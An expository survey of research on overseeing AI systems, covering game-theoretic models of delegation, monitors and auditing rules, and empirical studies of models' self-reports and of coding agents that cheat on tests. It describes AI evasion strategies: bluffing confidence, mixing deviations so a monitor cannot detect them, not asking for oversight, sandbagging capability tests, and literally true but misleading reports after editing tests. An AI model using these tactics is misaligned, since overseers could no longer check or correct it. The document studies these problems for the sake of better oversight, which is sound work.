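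Reporting low confidence also lets the AI avoid being tested, since the overseer sees a result only after delegating the task. An AI could exploit this by reporting low confidence even on easy tasks, but Arghal and colleagues show that under-reporting can benefit the AI only if the overseer thinks the probability of honesty is below one half. The overseer in their model never delegates a task just to learn about the AI. An overseer who planned further ahead would sometimes do so, which would make it harder for the AI to avoid being tested.

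They then had a language model play the AI's part and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. In cases where the theory predicts bluffing on every hard task, the model bluffed on 71.6% of them. Its stated expectations help explain the difference. When delegation was certain, the model put the chance that the overseer would act on a high report at 0.678 on average. It also behaved as if one failure could ruin its reputation, which was in fact robust.

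With real multiple-choice maths questions, the model had to estimate its own chance of being correct. Outside the game, its average confidence was 0.822 and its accuracy was 0.726, a gap of 0.096. The game doubled this gap to 0.192 and halved the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.90, accuracy fell from 86.8% outside the game to 74.0% in it.

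Arghal and colleagues estimate that a trusting overseer would lose 68% of the possible gains from delegation if the AI behaved as it did in the first setting. Knowing exactly how the AI distorts its reports would recover less than a third of that loss, because the rest comes from information that the reports no longer contain. The overseer would need another source for that information, such as a monitor. But the simulated overseer followed a formula, and two rounds are far fewer than most working relationships involve, so the 68% is best read as an illustration.

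### Checking a block of tasks

Results from a monitor can also become more useful as they accumulate. In the example from Liu described earlier, where an AI either follows its instructions or deviates in one of two ways, a single result from monitor P didn't help in deciding whether to audit the AI, while one from monitor Q helped a little.

Suppose the AI behaves the same way on two tasks, and the overseer decides once, after seeing both results. The two results from P match 50% of the time if the AI is following its instructions and 68% of the time under either deviation, so a match is evidence of a deviation. The average payoff rises from 0.667 to 0.787 with P, but only to 0.733 with Q. P is therefore the better monitor here, even though it was useless for a single task, but neither monitor is better for every decision in Blackwell's sense.

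Liu also applies the example to a continuing relationship, in which the overseer reviews tasks in blocks of n and restricts the AI's access after any adverse result in a block. The probabilities come from monitor Q, with its first result as the adverse one. The chance of at least one adverse result is 1 − (3/5)ⁿ under the first deviation and 1 − (4/15)ⁿ under the second. For three tasks these are 0.784 and 0.981. (Liu's text names the second result as the trigger, which would give 0.936 and 0.606, but the published formulas match the first.)

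Suppose a deviation gains the AI g and a restriction loses it L. The review comes after n tasks, and the AI discounts each task's delay by a factor δ. Liu's condition for deterring both deviations is that g is no greater than either

δⁿ[1 − (3/5)ⁿ]L or δⁿ[1 − (4/15)ⁿ]L

With δ = 0.9 and n = 3, these are 0.572L and 0.715L. The first is binding, so L must be at least 1.75 times g. A longer block is more likely to contain an adverse result but delays the restriction. With these numbers, a block of three tasks best deters the first deviation.

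The condition does not account for how often the overseer would restrict an AI that follows its instructions. Monitor Q gives such an AI an adverse result on half of its tasks, so the overseer would restrict it after 87.5% of three-task blocks. The first deviation makes a restriction less likely than following instructions does, so no penalty can deter it. The second raises the probability by only 0.106, so L would have to be about 13 times g to deter it. If the second result were the trigger instead, the rule could deter only the first deviation.

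With a longer record of 400 tasks, the overseer could use a better rule and restrict the AI if the first result appeared on fewer than 45% or more than 62% of them. About 2% of the time, this rule would wrongly restrict an AI that followed its instructions. It would catch either deviation at least 97% of the time if the AI kept to it throughout. The threat deters deviation only if the AI gives weight to a restriction 400 tasks away.

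A strategic AI could still defeat this rule by mixing its deviations. If it chose the first deviation on a random 70% of tasks and the second on the other 30%, Q would return its first result 50% of the time, the same rate as if the AI had followed its instructions. The overseer could not detect the difference, however many results it collected from Q. Choosing each deviation at random half the time would defeat P in the same way. To catch an AI that mixes deviations, the overseer needs a monitor whose results shift in the same direction under every deviation.

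An overseer can use evidence from current tasks to change the terms of later ones, for example by restricting the AI's access. In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, Tian (2026) builds a general theory of such arrangements, in which the overseer commits in advance to how reports, results and monitoring evidence will affect later permissions and rewards. Future permissions then act as an incentive, because an AI has more reason to behave well when it could lose more of them.

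Tian separates how informative the monitoring is from how the overseer uses and discloses the evidence. Better monitoring gives the overseer more options, but disclosing all the evidence may not be best, because disclosure can change how much the AI would gain from a hidden action. In the block example, if the AI learned of an adverse result on the first task, it would know that a restriction was already certain, and the rule would no longer deter it on the other two. The overseer could avoid this by keeping the results private until the end of the block.

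### An AI that decides when to ask

Some systems let the AI decide when a person should look at its work. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this with a pretrained AI that proposes an action at each step. The AI chooses whether to play (go ahead) or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | The proposal goes ahead | The proposal goes ahead |
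| **AI asks** | The proposal goes ahead | The human can replace or stop it |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the AI can bypass oversight entirely by not asking for it. They chose this design to represent settings where forcing an intervention is too expensive or impossible, and to isolate what would lead an AI to defer voluntarily.

Overman and Bayati's first guarantee is that if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing at some step, the human doesn't lose. It depends on two assumptions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, in which a single function Φ, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes behaviour. The human's payoff is then Φ plus a term that depends only on how the AI behaves. The second, which they call the ask-burden assumption, is that this extra term doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking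 to playing.

In the proof, if the switch benefits the AI, Φ must have risen. The human's payoff changes by that rise plus the change in the extra term. Neither is negative, so the human's payoff does not fall.

The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the AI and the human the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that if at least one pair of strategies is completely safe, then some safe pair uses the least possible oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight by changing strategy alone without making the pair unsafe. To use this reward, the designer must be able to specify which actions are unsafe.

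With a shared reward, the first guarantee is nearly true by definition, since whatever benefits the AI benefits the human. Small departures from a shared reward can add up. If each player's reward differs from the common part by at most κ per step, and future rewards are discounted by a factor γ, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI stops asking. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 40, while a reward of 1 at every step totals 100. An AI rewarded for approval regardless of quality departs much further from a shared reward than in this example.

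Overman and Bayati also tested whether the two players can learn to cooperate. In a grid world, the AI's original route ran through lava that designers had added after its training. The simulated human knew only how to avoid immediate danger and picked a random safe move when overseeing. After the pair trained together, they reached the goal without touching lava, and the rate of asking and overseeing had fallen from about 50% to 28%.

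A second test used tool-use tasks with incomplete instructions, such as a request to place a trade without specifying the amount. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played the AI and the human. After training, the AI asked at an average of 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw an average of 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. Both were trained on the same reward, which directly penalised unsafe steps. The test therefore shows that models can learn to coordinate when their interests match, but not how people would respond or what an AI with other aims would do.

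### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the Oversight Game, neither player has private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the same four moves and the players' shared goal, but the AI knows whether its proposal is sound, while only the human knows how much a bad result would matter. In this simplified "contextual-bandit" setting, an action doesn't change the situation in the next round, although what the players learn does carry over.

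In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the human operator can't see this. Pulling the item is worth 430 on average to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. Stopping the robot is worth 0. The operator initially puts the probability of a hazard, q, at 0.30.

Suppose that the operator doesn't treat a request for oversight as evidence. Letting the robot proceed is then worth (1 − q)430 − 840q. Overseeing and stopping it is worth −c_ov, where c_ov is the cost of overseeing. The operator therefore oversees when

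q > q* = (430 + c_ov)/(430 + 840)

With c_ov = 0, q* is about 0.339. This is the same trust threshold as before, because a 0.339 probability of a hazard means a 0.661 probability that the proposal is sound. At q = 0.30, the robot's action looks worth +49, so the operator trusts the robot even if it asks.

The robot has a cutoff too. It doesn't know whether it is dealing with an operator who would want to stop a hazardous action or one who would accept the action anyway. Let b be its probability for the first kind, and let a request cost 100. When the robot knows of a hazard and expects the first kind of operator to oversee, asking is worthwhile if b(840 − c_ov) > 100, so

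b > b* = 100/(840 − c_ov)

or about 0.119 with c_ov = 0.

Oversight therefore happens only when both beliefs are high enough. If q is too low, the operator would ignore the request, so the robot would spend 100 for nothing. If b is too low, the robot expects the operator to let the action proceed anyway. In the example, b is 0.5 but q is only 0.30, so the robot doesn't ask. It carries out an action it knows is hazardous, even though it shares the operator's goals.

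The cutoff q* disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when there is a hazard. The operator then treats a request as a report of a fault and stops the robot, however unlikely a hazard seemed beforehand. This raises the average payoff across sound and hazardous proposals by 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. The loss came from ignoring evidence in the robot's report. An interface could prevent this by telling the operator what a request means.

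Over several rounds the operator can also learn from outcomes. In this example one hazardous attempt is enough, because every result it can produce is at least twice as likely with a bad bracket as with a sound one, which raises q to at least 0.46. But nine times out of ten that attempt ends in a toppled stack or a dropped item. Tong shows that when the difference between sound and hazardous outcomes is less obvious, the expected number of attempts needed grows with the log-odds distance between q and q* and shrinks as each outcome becomes more informative.

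Alternatively, the robot can ask even when it expects the operator to trust it this time, so that the operator takes the next request seriously. When b is above b*/γ (about 0.132 for γ = 0.9), this does better on average than never asking, provided that the request affects the operator's decisions only from the next round and the robot keeps asking about hazards. Tong doesn't prove that this is the best policy, and the first hazardous action still goes ahead.

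In Tong's model, too, the AI can bypass oversight by not asking, because the human can't override a play. A robot that gained from finishing the job regardless of the damage would never ask, so the operator's willingness to oversee would make no difference. The operator would need a monitor that can check the robot's actions without waiting for a request, and stop them.

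## How much authority to give the monitor

A monitor that can stop an AI makes decisions as well as supplying evidence, so its own preferences affect what the AI does. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask how much authority such a monitor should have if it understands the AI but not the task.

### A monitor that knows the AI but not the task

Suppose an AI decides how much foreign currency a company should buy. The right amount θ, in millions, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The AI knows θ but would like to buy θ + b, where b is its bias. If it buys an amount a, the overseer loses

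(a − θ)²

The monitor never learns θ. It does see b, perhaps by reading the AI's reasoning, but it has a bias w of its own and would like the AI to buy θ + w. The overseer knows w and how likely each value of b is, and chooses among three arrangements before the monitor sees b:

- **Approval:** the monitor either lets the AI buy what it likes or rejects it, in which case the company buys a standard 0.5.
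- **Limits:** the monitor chooses which amounts to permit, and the AI picks the one it likes best.
- **Rewards:** the monitor attaches a reward to each amount, and the AI weighs the reward against its own preference.

Each arrangement keeps all the monitor's options from the previous one and adds new ones. More authority therefore never hurts the monitor, but it can hurt the overseer, because the monitor uses it to move purchases towards θ + w.

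Under approval, the overseer loses b² if the monitor approves and 1/12 if it rejects. The monitor compares the same two choices by its own standard and approves when

(b − w)² ≤ 1/12 + w²

Under limits, let d be the difference b − w. If d is between −1/2 and 1/2, the overseer loses

d² − (4/3)|d|³ + 2wd(1 − 2|d|) + w²

For larger differences, the monitor fixes the purchase at w + 1/2, and the overseer loses 1/12 + w². Under rewards, the purchase exactly matches the monitor's preference, and the overseer loses w².

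### The three arrangements compared

Let w be 0.1, and let b be 0.3 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

| Arrangement | Monitor's choice if b = 0 | Monitor's choice if b = 0.3 | Overseer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approve | Approve | 0.09p |
| Limits | Minimum purchase of 0.2 | Maximum purchase of 0.9 | 0.0027 + 0.0607p |
| Rewards | Add 0.2 per million bought | Subtract 0.4 per million bought | 0.01 |

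Approval is best when p is below about 0.091, limits are best between there and about 0.121, and rewards are best above that. The monitor's interference does some harm when the AI is unbiased, so it is worthwhile only if biased AIs are common enough.

When the AI's bias b is 0.3, the monitor approves a purchase that the overseer would reject. The overseer loses 0.09 if the purchase is approved and 0.083 if it is rejected. The monitor shares part of the AI's bias, so its own losses are 0.04 and 0.093, and it approves. Any monitor with a bias w above about 0.011 would do the same. The monitor in the table approves everything, so the outcome is the same as with no monitor.

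A more biased monitor should get less authority. If p is 0.05, rewards are best when w is below about 0.058, limits are best when w is between about 0.058 and 0.083, and approval is best when w is higher.

The comparison leaves out an option that needs no monitor, which is for the overseer to set one maximum purchase for every AI. According to a formula from the same paper, the best maximum is 1 − √E[b²], where E[b²] is the average squared bias. When p is 0.1, the maximum is 0.905 and the overseer loses 0.0066, less than under any of the three arrangements. In this example, the overseer's maximum does better than both approval and limits whenever p is above zero, and better than rewards until p reaches about 0.154. The monitor's knowledge of b is useful here only if the monitor sets rewards, because its bias more than cancels the advantage of tailored limits.

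### A menu that makes the monitor's bias harmless

Bergemann and colleagues show that the overseer can do even better by writing a menu of reward schedules and letting the monitor only choose among them. The menu has one schedule for each possible value of b. Between 0 and 1, the schedule for a bias of b̂ subtracts 2b̂ for every million the AI buys, which exactly cancels that bias. If the monitor picks the schedule that matches the AI's true bias, the AI buys θ and the overseer loses nothing.

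But a biased monitor might pick a different schedule. If the AI's bias is 0.3 and the menu includes a schedule for 0.2, a monitor with a bias of w = 0.1 would prefer that schedule, because it leaves the AI with a bias of 0.1, the same as the monitor's. To prevent this, each schedule also permits two extreme actions, such as buying 1.6 million or selling 0.6 million, and forbids everything else outside the normal range. The rewards for the extremes are just large enough that the AI takes one when its remaining bias pushes its preferred purchase above 1 million or below 0, which never happens under the right schedule.

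With the schedule for 0.2, the AI buys θ + 0.1 as long as θ is below 0.9, which is what the monitor wants. When θ is above 0.9, the AI buys 1.6 million. The monitor's average loss is 0.030, compared with 0.010 from the right schedule, so it picks the right one. If w̄ is the largest bias the monitor could have in either direction, the upper extreme must be greater than

1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄)

or about 1.56 when w̄ is 0.1. The overseer needs to know this bound but not w itself.

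The construction assumes that the monitor reads b perfectly and that the AI responds exactly to the rewards. A small misreading triggers the extreme actions. Suppose the monitor acts on a reading of b that is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. The overseer then loses about 0.022 on average with the menu, but only 0.0125 if the monitor sets rewards freely. The menu protects the overseer from a monitor with the wrong preferences, but it makes the monitor's misreadings more harmful.

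### Tests that an AI can fail on purpose

Developers usually can't observe an AI's bias or abilities directly, so they rely on tests. An AI that expects a good score to bring tighter restrictions has a reason to sandbag, meaning to do badly on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an AI can hide abilities but can't fake them.

Under this assumption, a revelation principle holds. Whatever an overseer can achieve with a complicated scheme of tests and messages, it can also achieve by asking the AI for its preferences and abilities and then recommending an action, with rewards that make it best for the AI to answer truthfully and follow the recommendation. The rewards must also deter the AI from combining the two deviations, by first pretending to be weak and then doing something it had claimed it couldn't do.

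Suppose an AI of capability c can buy at most c, and its bias b depends on c. An overseer who knew c would set a maximum of 1 − b or c, whichever is lower. If bias rises with capability as b = 0.4c − 0.1, the best maximum is 0.70 for an AI with c = 1 and 0.78 for one with c = 0.8. If the overseer relied on capability scores, the stronger AI would deliberately score 0.8 to get the higher maximum. To prevent this, the maximum must never fall as the score rises. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises with capability, the overseer can do no better than to ignore the scores and set one maximum for all AIs.

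If bias falls with capability, as in b = 0.5 − 0.4c, the best maximums are 0.90 and 0.80. The stronger AI has no reason to hide its capability and the weaker one can't imitate it, so testing works as well as knowing c. A developer who ties permissions to test scores therefore relies on a particular relationship between capability and bias, which is an assumption of the model.

### Spending on alignment and on monitoring

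When an overseer sets a single maximum purchase, two properties of the AI's training matter: the mean bias it produces, b̄, and the variance of that bias, σ². Bergemann and colleagues call low variance "interpretability", because understanding a model reduces the designer's uncertainty about its bias. If no possible bias is too large, the best maximum is

1 − √(b̄² + σ²)

The choice of instrument depends only on b̄² + σ², so mean alignment and interpretability are substitutes in that choice. When the sum is 0.10, for example, the best maximum is 0.684 regardless of how much comes from each term.

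Alignment and predictability are each worth more when the other is greater, because a better-aligned AI gets more freedom, and predictability makes that freedom safer. In the table, an AI's bias, b, is equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below its mean. The last column, calculated from the same model, shows what the overseer would gain by learning each AI's bias and setting that AI's maximum accordingly.

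| Mean bias | Overseer's loss | Gain if every AI had the mean bias | Gain from learning each AI's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0154 | 0.0068 | 0.0008 |
| 0.3 | 0.0549 | 0.0009 | 0.0029 |
| 0.4 | 0.0726 | −0.0021 | 0.0039 |

The third column shows that lowering the mean bias and removing the variance are complements, since removing the variance helps most when the mean is low. At a mean of 0.4, removing the variance does harm, because the maximum already restrains the more biased AIs and the overseer loses the benefit of the less biased ones.

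The last column shows the opposite pattern. "Interpretability" could describe either making AIs more alike or finding out how they differ. The complementarity result supports spending on more predictable training once average bias is low, but it doesn't support cutting the budget for a monitor that measures individual AIs when average bias is high, because the monitor's findings are most valuable then.

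Being able to set a limit also changes which training method is best. Bergemann and colleagues give an example in which training can lower the AI's mean bias only by making the bias less predictable. An overseer who gives the AI full freedom would choose a mean of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. An overseer who can set a maximum would choose a lower mean of 0.28 and accept a standard deviation of 0.20.

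### Scoring one AI's report against another's

The scoring rules described earlier compare a report with the truth, which the overseer may never learn. Peer scoring instead compares the report with one from another AI.

We can read an example from Bergemann and colleagues as an investment decision. The investment is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, two AIs see favourable evidence. If it is bad, one of them, chosen at random, sees unfavourable evidence. Both AIs always want to invest, but the overseer wants them to invest only if the investment is good.

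If one AI's evidence is favourable, there is a two-thirds chance that the other AI's is too. If it is unfavourable, the other's is certain to be favourable. The overseer treats each AI's report as the corresponding forecast of what the other AI will report. It scores the forecast by doubling the probability assigned to the other AI's actual report and subtracting the sum of the squares of all the forecast's probabilities.

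| AI's report | Score if the other reports "favourable" | Score if the other reports "unfavourable" |
|---|---|---|
| "Favourable" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Unfavourable" | 1 | −1 |

If the other AI is honest, an AI with favourable evidence has an expected payoff of 5/9 for telling the truth and 1/3 for lying. With unfavourable evidence, the expected payoffs are 1 and 7/9, so honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. The overseer also cancels the AIs' preference for investing and attaches an infinite penalty to any action other than the recommended one, so the AIs invest exactly when they should.

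Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method can produce any behaviour the AIs are capable of, if AIs with different private information or preferences also have different beliefs about each other. The overseer has to know those beliefs and multiply the score by at least M/δ, where M is the largest possible difference in how two types of AI value an outcome and δ is the smallest squared distance between their beliefs. In the example, δ is 2/9. If the two forecasts were 67% and 66%, δ would be 0.0002 and the multiplier would have to be at least 5,000 times M. Rewards that large may be possible when they are just numbers in a training program, but a company paying for AI services couldn't offer them. Bergemann and colleagues describe the result as a benchmark.

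The method also allows bad equilibria. Suppose one AI always reports "favourable" and the other always reports "unfavourable". Neither can raise its score by changing its report, yet the reports contain no information. The overseer never invests and is right only half the time.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested a version in which the overseer doesn't need to know the AIs' beliefs. A separate "expert" model predicts one AI's answer with and without seeing another's. The second AI's score is how much seeing its answer raises the log probability that the expert gives the first AI's answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter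 judge worked less well.

However, the scores are a poor guide to whether a single answer is correct. Their correlation with correctness was at most 0.19, and it was negative when the expert had 7 billion parameters. In a test with four AIs and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the AIs were deceptive. The scores were more reliable against deceptive majorities when the expert was much smaller. Peer scores may also fail to penalise errors that the AIs share, since one AI's error then helps to predict another's answer.

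Bergemann and colleagues also show how to use two AIs with opposing biases when nobody can observe either bias. Suppose the overseer knows that the second AI's bias is always the exact opposite of the first's. The overseer can then work out both biases from the difference between the AIs' purchases, and a reward that depends on this difference can cancel them almost completely. With biases of 0.3 and −0.3, one such reward reduces the errors from 0.3 to 0.03 in each direction, and a steeper one would reduce them further. But if the biases are actually 0.3 and −0.2, both AIs buy about 0.05 too much, however steep the reward is.

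### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The ranking of the three arrangements depends heavily on the quadratic loss. Suppose the monitor makes the same choices as before, but the overseer loses 1 if the purchase misses θ by more than some tolerance and nothing otherwise. With a tolerance of 0.2, rewards are best whenever p is above zero, because the purchase under rewards always misses by 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.05, that miss is always too large. Approval is then best until p reaches 0.6, and limits are best after that.

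The rewards arrangement also relies on the AI's bias being a constant shift. A reward that depends only on the amount bought can correct an AI that always buys too much, but not one that prefers to buy a lot when θ is low and little when θ is high. Bergemann and colleagues give a general test for whether such a reward can work. If an AI would gain in total by swapping the actions assigned to different situations, no reward based on the action alone can make it follow the assignment.

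Knowing the monitor's bias is harder than the example suggests. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested language models as monitors on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. The monitors failed to report risky or incorrect actions more often when the action appeared in their own earlier turn of the conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Telling a monitor that the same model had produced the action didn't have this effect. Developers often test monitors on fixed examples, so they could miss this bias.

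This kind of leniency shows how a measured w could be wrong, though it isn't the same as a preference for larger purchases. If p were 0.1 and an overseer believed w was 0.05, the overseer would let the monitor set rewards and expect to lose 0.0025. If w were really 0.15, the loss would be 0.0225, compared with 0.009 under approval. The menu of prepared schedules avoids this mistake as long as the true bias is within the assumed bound.

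The model is also static. Bergemann and colleagues point out that one "action" could stand for a long sequence of steps, but an overseer may want to change the arrangement partway through. Tian uses their model as a benchmark for a theory in which an AI's aims and abilities change over time. In one special case, the restrictions needed because the AI starts with private information shrink steadily, which supports granting autonomy in stages. But the restrictions needed because the overseer can't see the AI's actions may not shrink, so the best permissions don't necessarily loosen at every stage.

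A commentary on the economics blog Knowledge Problem argues that incentives alone don't determine who may change the rules when conditions shift. The power to change them can undermine the menu of prepared schedules. An overseer who saw the AI about to buy 1.6 million would want to limit the purchase to 1 million. If the monitor expected this, it would lose almost nothing by choosing the schedule for 0.2 when the true bias is 0.3, so it would no longer have a reason to choose the right one.

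## What current models' self-reports and monitors reveal

The running example uses invented rates. Its AI reports 40% of its faults, and its monitor catches 70% of faults while flagging 10% of sound outputs. Researchers have begun to measure these rates in real systems. The measured rates vary widely between models, and several are too low for a clean report or a clean check to justify accepting an output.

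### How often models report themselves

In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor as they worked. A model that used the tool had to state what it had done wrong, how serious it was, and which passage showed it. The tasks contained temptations, such as a hint that might sway the answer to a science problem, a supposedly leaked answer, or a personal detail that might bias a recommendation. GPT-5 read each whole session, including the model's reasoning, and its judgement of whether the model had misbehaved served as the ground truth.

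When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it. Suppose an AI reports 16% of its faulty outputs and never reports a sound one. All sound outputs and 84% of faulty ones then go unreported, so the absence of a report has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.84, or 1.19, in favor of the output being sound. That raises the probability that the output is sound from 0.80 to only 0.826. Reaching the 0.90 threshold takes a ratio of 2.25, which means the AI would have to report at least 56% of its faulty outputs.

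Even the 16% may be too high. It appears to be the number of reports divided by the number of warranted cases, since the same measure reaches 147% in another condition. It could therefore include reports about sessions in which nothing went wrong. In some warranted cases the output was sound, because the judge also counted misbehaviour that appeared only in the reasoning or actions.

No model labelled any report as high severity. Across all conditions, the models reported 478 cases that the judge rated medium or high, but they labelled 474 of them low. An overseer who followed up only the reports marked as serious would have missed nearly all of these. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models never report high-severity misbehaviour, but these figures from their appendix suggest that the models did report some serious misbehaviour and understated its severity.

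Pressure to report increased the number of reports but did not improve their quality. When the instructions required at least one tool call, gpt-oss-120b filed reports at a rate of about 72%, although only about 57% of cases warranted one. If these rates count each session once, it reported at least 35% of the sessions in which it had done nothing wrong.

The models also preferred the monitor that seemed least strict. When otherwise identical tool descriptions called the human monitors junior, senior and lead, the models sent almost no reports to the lead. An overseer should therefore assign the monitor instead of letting the AI choose.

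Golchin and Wetter interpret the low reporting rate as unwillingness, since all four models are good at using tools. But a model might also fail to detect that a hint had influenced it. Because GPT-5's judgments determine which cases count as warranted, the study can't measure how often those judgments were wrong.

### False confessions

An admission is strong evidence of a fault only if the AI rarely admits faults it doesn't have. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to four of these traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Each trait had only 40 questions, but the difference between the models is large.

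Suppose an AI admits 16% of its faults. If it also falsely admits a fault in 2.5% of sound outputs, an admission is 6.4 times as likely when the output is faulty as when it is sound. If it does so in 17.5% of sound outputs, an admission is no evidence of a fault.

Training a model to describe its own hidden behaviour reduces false confessions but doesn't eliminate them. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), when reports from trained models were wrong, they most often named a distinctive behaviour that the model didn't have. An auditor who believed such a report would look for the wrong problem, which is worse than having no report.

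Asking a model in advance how it would behave doesn't work well. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the correlation between models' direct predictions and their behaviour was only 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Asking them to compare two situations raised the correlation to 0.22. But asking about AI assistants in general gave 0.16, so much of the models' accuracy may have come from general knowledge of AI assistants rather than knowledge of themselves.

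### Admission rates after retraining

An overseer who measures how often an AI admits its failures may have to measure again after every training run. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model 20 times with the same procedure. The model had to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target, so a program could check every answer exactly. The training rewarded only correct answers, and the model already tended to admit failures before it began.

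The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. If none of them made false admissions, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 1.35 for the least forthcoming model and 10.3 for the most forthcoming. In the running example, the posterior after silence would be 0.843 for the first model and 0.976 for the second. The overseer should reject the first model's output and accept the second's, although the two would score nearly the same on a test of accuracy.

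When Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations during training, which affects rounding, the admission rate ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. The reward didn't depend on admissions, so nothing in training kept the rate stable.

Use of the phrase "Thanks for the question" showed the same drift. When no rule governed the phrase, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the models should use it, 19 of the 20 final models followed the rule perfectly.

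One remedy is to penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour on problems it fails. This made admission rates much more consistent, but the smaller models then solved fewer problems. Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, so admission rates could vary by a different amount in leading systems. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to check before training whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support, but its experiments also used small models.

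### Training models to confess

Developers can also train models directly to admit misbehavior. In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described training models to confess their violations after finishing a task. In 2026, Lee, Yueh-Han and Korbak trained agents to call a reporting tool when they were scheming. According to Golchin and Wetter, this training reduced undetected scheming more than comparable external monitors did.

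Whether this justifies trusting an output when the model reports no fault depends on how often the model misses real faults and how often it reports false ones. In the running example, a model that never reported false faults would have to report at least 56% of its real ones before outputs with no reported fault could be accepted. If it reported faults in 10% of sound outputs, it would have to report at least 60% of its real ones.

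A harder problem is whether the training carries over to real use. For *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts on how oversight may become harder. The report describes most training of this kind as being at an early stage, and the experts disagreed about whether it would generalise. A model could learn to confess only in situations that resemble training. Many of the experts still thought such methods could become a central part of oversight with enough work.

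### Reports compared with reasoning

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, compared what coding agents wrote in their reasoning with what they told the user. They created 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a task would be accepted only if every test passed. An agent cheated if it edited the test file or wrote code to satisfy the bad test, and the code showed whether it had done either.

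Seven models attempted each task under six conditions, for 120 episodes per model. Two judge models then read the reasoning, code and report from each of the 467 episodes that involved cheating. The table counts only what both judges agreed on.

| Model | Episodes with cheating | Report explained the conflict clearly | Report disclosed it at least partly | Agent recognised the conflict but didn't disclose it |
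|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 61% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 60% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 59% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 14% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – | – |

Many of the misleading reports were literally true. An agent that had changed its code to satisfy the bad test could correctly write that all tests passed. In some reports, the agent mentioned the special case in neutral terms without saying that it broke the specification. A keyword search found only 95 reports that flagged the conflict, while the judges found 259 that disclosed it at least partly.

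The agent's reasoning was more revealing than its report, and in 97% of the episodes with cheating it showed that the agent had recognised the conflict. Both judges found the report silent or misleading in at most 172 episodes, and in 159 of those (at least 92%) the reasoning still showed this.

But a monitor that flagged every agent that recognised the conflict would also flag honest ones. The two Claude models never cheated, yet they must have recognised it too, because they told the user about the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 episodes. An agent calling its own approach a hack or cheating might be a better warning sign, but agents did so in only 34% of the episodes with cheating. Ozer and Nti didn't apply these codes to honest episodes, so their study measures reports and reasoning together but doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

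When an overseer knows there is something to disclose, silence about it can be strong evidence of cheating. Here, about 1% of the honest Claude reports did not mention the conflict, while about 70% of the cheating agents' reports did not explain it clearly. The exact ratio means little because the comparison mixes different models and two measures of disclosure. Still, an overseer could plant a contradiction in a task and check whether the report mentions it.

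Cheating was easier to prevent than to detect. When Ozer and Nti added an instruction saying that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes. Telling agents that a human auditor would review every file change reduced cheating by Kimi K3 from 57 of 60 episodes to 26, and by GPT-5.6 Sol from 97% to 75%, but made little difference to the other three models that cheated.

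### Monitors that read actions, reasoning or both

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three kinds of automated monitor. One reads only the model's written reasoning, one reads only its actions and outputs, and one reads everything. The monitoring model, GPT-5.6 Sol, must determine whether a hint changed the model's answer, which steps the model took, or whether its code exploited a flaw in the tests, depending on the task. A separate grader supplies the correct answers to these questions.

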